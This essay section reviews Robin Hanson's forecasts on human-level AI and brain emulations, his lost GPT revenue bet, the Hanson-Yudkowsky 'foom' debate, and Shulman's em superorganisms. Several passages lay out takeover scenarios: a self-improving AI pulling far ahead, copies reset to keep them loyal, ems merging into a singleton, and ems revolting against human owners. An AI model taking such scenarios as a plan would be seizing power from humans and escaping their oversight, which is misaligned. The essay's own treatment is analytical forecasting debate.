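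When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that his median date for human-level AI was roughly 2150. He was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on that. He also guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to get there first. This is a noticeable retreat from his estimates of a century for emulations and two to four centuries for de novo AI, which should have made emulation a heavy favourite.

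A 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution included a segment on reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years, straight after one on an innovation pause lasting several centuries. Hanson expects falling populations to cause this pause, so the range may describe the time left before progress stalls more than his forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. He repeated his worry about the pause in 2025. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, he writes that transformative AI will probably come eventually, but perhaps not before the pause.

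He also bet that the GPT line of models would generate less than $1 billion in customer revenue before 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet*. When the question closed, 360 forecasters collectively gave him a 0.1 percent chance of winning, and he lost. On the prediction market page *Will OpenAI have $1 billion in revenue in 2025?*, one trader remarked that OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, had already passed $2 billion.

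Losing the bet is awkward for Hanson because he had long told people to ignore demonstrations and watch what customers pay, and he misjudged what they would pay. The loss does not show that AI was transforming the economy, since a billion dollars is only about a thousandth of one percent of world output.

### What people pay AI to do

Hanson's economic standard, which compares how much the world pays for different contributions to output, is still worth considering. The world pays far more for human labour than for machines, more for machines than for computers, and more for computers than for AI. He proposed to start worrying about AI displacing people when AI's share became large. In 2025 he said to watch growth in gross domestic product and workforce participation, and predicted that AI would take decades to move them noticeably. The title of his 2025 piece plays on GPT, which economists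 use to mean "general purpose technology". Steam, electricity and personal computers are technologies of this kind, and all spread slowly because firms had to reorganise their work around them.

By these measures, the world of 2026 looks much less changed than it does to a mathematician. Most American adults are still in the labour force. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese edition of a paper on AI and our economic future, notes that American income per head has grown steadily by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. He explains that even brilliant AI might not change this rate for some time, because tasks depend on one another and the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. If AI does nine tenths of a job instantly and for free, the worker still has to do the remaining tenth, and can produce at most ten times as much as before.

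Furman (2026), who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council's staff of thirty-five did. This is one man's judgement of one unusual office, and many of his friends and former colleagues disagreed. Even if he is right, the office would still need about ten people. The economy still needs human labour, so by Hanson's 1994 definition human-level AI has not arrived.

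Revenue also gives sceptics less support than it used to. When 80,000 Hours reviewed why people's AI forecasts had changed in 2026, the first evidence it cited was the rapid growth in AI companies' revenue. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* uses revenue as one measure of progress, along with how much AI speeds up programmers. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argues that caution about evidence may have favoured long forecasts five or ten years ago, when there were few clear trends, but he is no longer sure it does.

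Hanson's comparison with steam and electricity also concerns a different delay from the one in his survey. Steam engines worked for decades before they transformed the economy, and the delay came from putting them to use. His survey was supposed to measure how long researchers would need to make human-level AI work. Jones thinks the remaining weak links will slow AI's effects but could still be overcome over some decades, perhaps lifting growth above 5 percent a year. If the wait is for firms to reorganise, de novo AI needs decades rather than the centuries Hanson once estimated, and ems have to be ready within those decades to arrive first.

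## Would emulations arriving first have spread power among many?

If ems come first, Hanson expects a multipolar transition, in which machine minds come to run the world but many parties hold power and none dominates. He reasons mostly as an economist, starting from the fact that anyone with the hardware can copy an em and put the copy to work immediately.

### Cheap copies and falling wages

In 1994 Hanson imagined an em who works as a contract lawyer, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have her training, so it could earn a lawyer's wage and repay a loan for its hardware. If, for example, lawyers earn $100 an hour and the hardware rents for $5, copying is very profitable, and people will keep doing it until the wage drops to about the least that any em lawyer will accept. A few willing ems are enough to cause this drop, since their copies can fill the whole profession.

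In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicted that almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of the hardware, or at most $20 in this example. He expected this by the time about 1,000 people had become ems who compete for jobs and researchers had found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Most of the pay would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person.

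Total wealth would still rise, because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. Humans who own shares or land would get richer, while those with only their labour to sell would lose their livelihoods. Clans, firms, cities and owners of capital would therefore share power. Hanson expects ordinary humans to live comfortably, but at the margins of this world.

Hanson thinks no clan can pull far ahead, because nobody understands minds well enough to redesign one. An em's makers can adjust it slightly, as a drug would, but they can't make it far more intelligent than its rivals.

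### Sudden change with no single winner

All of this could happen quickly. Hanson predicted a "sharp transition" in 1994, and in *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) he wrote that in less than a decade the world economy would start doubling every month or faster. He was extending a pattern from the ages of foraging, farming and industry. Each time, growth was steady until it sped up more than a hundredfold in less than one of the old doubling times. The economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so if it grew a hundred times faster, it would double about every two months.

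An economy can change this quickly without one party taking it over. In *Emulations Go Foom*, a 2008 blog post, Hanson predicted that hardly anyone would stake a trillion dollars on a project with a 1 percent chance of producing a working em, but that dozens of groups would try once the stake fell below a billion. Most would fail within ten years. When one succeeded, the news would bring its rivals enormous investment. Hanson doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead, because he couldn't imagine many different ways to build an em. The leader's first ems might cost more than human workers, and rivals could overtake it while it cut costs, satisfied regulators and found customers. He thought the winning country might at most dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

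But a year is a long time in an em economy. If a group could double its wealth every month on its own, after a year it would be about 4,000 times richer than a rival that started with the same wealth and didn't grow. Hanson can answer that the year's lead would come before ems are cheap, while the economy still grows at its old pace, and that no firm can double monthly without everyone else's factories. This is a good answer if the first ems are slow and expensive.

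Whether the first ems are slow and expensive depends on which of the three technologies (computers, scans and cell models) is ready last. Hanson argued in 1994 that if computers are already cheap enough to run the first ems very fast, those ems will gain a great deal of experience before anyone else can compete. Billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might then take almost all the jobs. He therefore opposed delaying ems by law, because computers would keep improving during the delay and make the eventual transition more sudden and more unequal.

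If cheaper computers are the last thing ems need, their era will begin gradually, and many groups will have time to enter the market. It will begin abruptly if cell models come last, because the hardware for millions of copies will already exist. Waiting for scans would have a similar effect and would favor whoever could afford the microscopes. Cell models are the least certain of the three today, so an abrupt and unequal start looks more likely.

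### A few large steps or many small ones

Hanson's main opponent on these questions was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shared the blog with him and founded the institute that became MIRI. They debated in writing in late 2008 and live in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In the live debate, Yudkowsky defended and Hanson opposed the motion that the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had (Hanson 2011, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*).

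Yudkowsky began *The First World Takeover* with the origin of life, when the first molecule that copied itself set off natural selection. No other process on Earth was searching for better designs, so the molecule's descendants took over without sharing anything with other molecules. In later posts he pointed out that natural selection very rarely improved how selection works, and that people do science with brains they can't rewrite. An AI that could rewrite its own code would use each improvement to find the next.

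He compared the difference to pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed (dx/dt = c), the distance x grows linearly. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered (dx/dt = kx), x grows exponentially. He expected an AI below some threshold of ability to make no progress and one above it to "go foom", pulling far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson replied that economists had studied for decades which innovations raise growth rates, and that an improvement to the way people make improvements need not be big. He thought that AI, like most technology, would advance in many small steps that rivals could copy. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen* he called the idea that a single team will "invent" general AI "pretty crazy". He made an exception for ems, which are an all-or-nothing technology, so he expected them to displace people over a short period while other software improved gradually.

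Yudkowsky did not think ems by themselves would cause an intelligence explosion, since they were "just people in silicon instead of carbon". But he objected to Hanson's claim that developers would soon make ems several orders of magnitude cheaper. He argued that anyone who could do that without driving the ems insane could also make them smarter. Hanson answered that the first ems would probably simulate far more detail than necessary. Hanson is probably right about the early cost reductions, because developers can leave out a detail and check whether the em still behaves normally, without any theory of thought. But developers who run thousands of such tests can also look for changes that make an em better at its job, so the difficulty of redesigning ems is a less reliable barrier than he suggested.

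The size of the steps also affects how much warning people get. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that if human-level AI arrives in one step, on average two centuries from now, there is a half-percent chance that it arrives next year. If it takes many small steps and the world is far from the last of them, the chance is much lower.

### How long the em era would last

Even if many clans share power at first, that will hardly matter if human-level de novo AI arrives almost immediately afterward. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon called brain emulation "not a stable resting point".

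Hanson answers that the em era would last an estimated ten months. In his estimate, about 150 years of AI research at past rates would remain when ems arrive. He counts that research as ten economic doublings because the economy grows mainly through innovation.

Critics reply that ems could work on AI directly. If a million ems took over from a thousand average researchers, and each em was a hundred times as good as one of them and ran at a million times human speed, research would go a hundred billion times faster. Three centuries of work at the old pace would take a tenth of a second.

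Hanson had several replies:

- **Cost.** An em at a million times human speed costs at least a million times as much to run, so this team costs as much as a trillion ordinary ems. If the em workforce began at the size of today's human one, roughly 3.5 billion, it would have to double about fifteen times before such a team took up only 1 percent of it. By Hanson's count, the em era would already be over.
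- **Diminishing returns.** Where economists have measured it, progress looks closer to the square root of the number of researchers. This reply isn't enough by itself, because the square root of a hundred billion is still about 316,000, and at that speed three centuries take eight hours.
- **Innovation outside research.** Most useful innovation comes from people doing other work, and countries that spend more on formal research don't grow much faster.
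- **Other fields speed up too.** Fast ems would also accelerate most other kinds of innovation, so AI would not gain much on the rest of the economy.

Cost and diminishing returns have a much stronger effect together than separately. Suppose a million ems start work on AI at ordinary human speed, their number doubles every month with the economy, and the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of their number. If the remaining work would have taken a thousand human researchers 150 years, the ems finish it in about nine months. If only a thousand ems start, they take about nineteen months. Hanson's figure of ten months is therefore reasonable if he is right about how much work remains.

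He also thought the em era could last longer than ten months. Progress in computer hardware, which had helped AI, was likely to slow. If half the growth of an em economy came from building more ems, the same ten steps of innovation would take twenty doublings.

Wages would fall and clans would compete as long as ems did jobs that other software could not, no matter how far away de novo AI was. But the length of the em era and much of Hanson's confidence do depend on his estimate that AI progress will be slow. He originally gave the book a 5 percent chance of being a useful guide to the future. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised this to 80 percent because he thought no team would suddenly invent general AI, so ems would find plenty of work left to do. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, traced much of Hanson's disagreement with people worried about AI risk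 to the same long timelines.

### Armies of copies

Shulman thought ems themselves could concentrate power. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), he measured knowledge by s, the researcher-years spent on em design. Knowledge grows at the rate ds/dt = h × e, where h is a project's computing hardware and e is the number of em researchers each unit of hardware can run. Research reduces the hardware each em needs, so e rises with s. If e is proportional to s, knowledge grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware makes it grow ten times as fast. Shulman expected a government to seize the leading project and give it much of the country's computing power, which would cause explosive progress.

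Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a project using its own ems for research gives up the rent it could have charged for them, so its researchers aren't really cheaper than anyone else's. This is correct if the leader rents ems to its rivals. But Shulman assumed that the leader would keep the design secret and not rent out its ems, in which case rivals could not hire em researchers at any price.

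Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described groups of related ems whose members would willingly die for a shared goal. Such a group would save the state of an em when it was rested, productive and loyal, and test copies of it exhaustively. It would run each copy for a short time, delete it, and start a new one from the same saved state, so the workers would never tire and their values would never drift. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let the group outbid everyone else for computers.

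A government could also staff its army and police with such copies and assign one to watch every resident. Shulman imagined a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90 percent of its own people. Self-interested individuals would see that outcome as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace the lost copies on captured hardware. Rival superorganisms might also agree to joint inspections and merge into a singleton, one power that governs the world.

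Shulman thought a singleton could be either good or bad. Years before *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom had warned that ems with objectionable values might take over, and that unrestrained competition among ems might eliminate happiness and humour. A singleton increases the first danger but could prevent the second.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that teams often share values but nations mostly don't, because keeping the values of a large group aligned is difficult. He also argued that copies that are repeatedly reset to one saved state can't combine what they learn in different jobs, so the group would innovate less. He thought contracts and property rights could bring most of the same gains, since an em can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. He concluded that em organisations might be somewhat larger than human ones but would not span the world.

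This answer works better for firms than for police forces. A guard who forgets each shift loses little that matters to the job, and contracts are useless unless someone enforces them. Hanson himself wrote in *The Age of Em* that strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems, partly because leaders could run faster and give trusted jobs to their own short-lived copies.

The two men also disagreed about whether rich humans would be safe. In 1994 Hanson compared an em revolt to short people killing all the tall ones, which he thought unlikely because the two groups live and work together and the killers would have to wonder who was next. He therefore wanted ems to share human institutions instead of living apart as slaves. Shulman replied in 2008 that most genocides of the previous century had targeted unusually prosperous minorities, and that human owners would be such a minority.

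### Many powers without ems

A multipolar outcome doesn't require ems, and Hanson never thought it did. In a grant proposal on the website of Open Philanthropy, which funds AI risk research, he offered to spend three years studying a multipolar world in which AI came from a fairly steady accumulation of software. Late 2026 looks much like that world in one respect, since several companies in the United States and China have AI of similar strength. Deep learning was a bigger step than he expected, but it spread to many developers, as he thought new methods would.

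However, de novo AI lacks two of the things that were supposed to keep ems in balance. First, developers can redesign it and already use it to help them do so, whereas Hanson's clans were stuck with minds that nobody understood. Second, ems would come from perhaps a thousand people with different loyalties, while a few companies train the leading AI models and can run millions of copies of each. These copies resemble Shulman's superorganisms more than ems do, because a language model can start every task from the same saved state and its developer doesn't need to find a person willing to be deleted.

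For now, power is spread among the companies and governments that control the models and data centres, which are far fewer than the clans Hanson describes. Power could become more concentrated if one company or government used AI to improve AI faster than the others could copy its methods.
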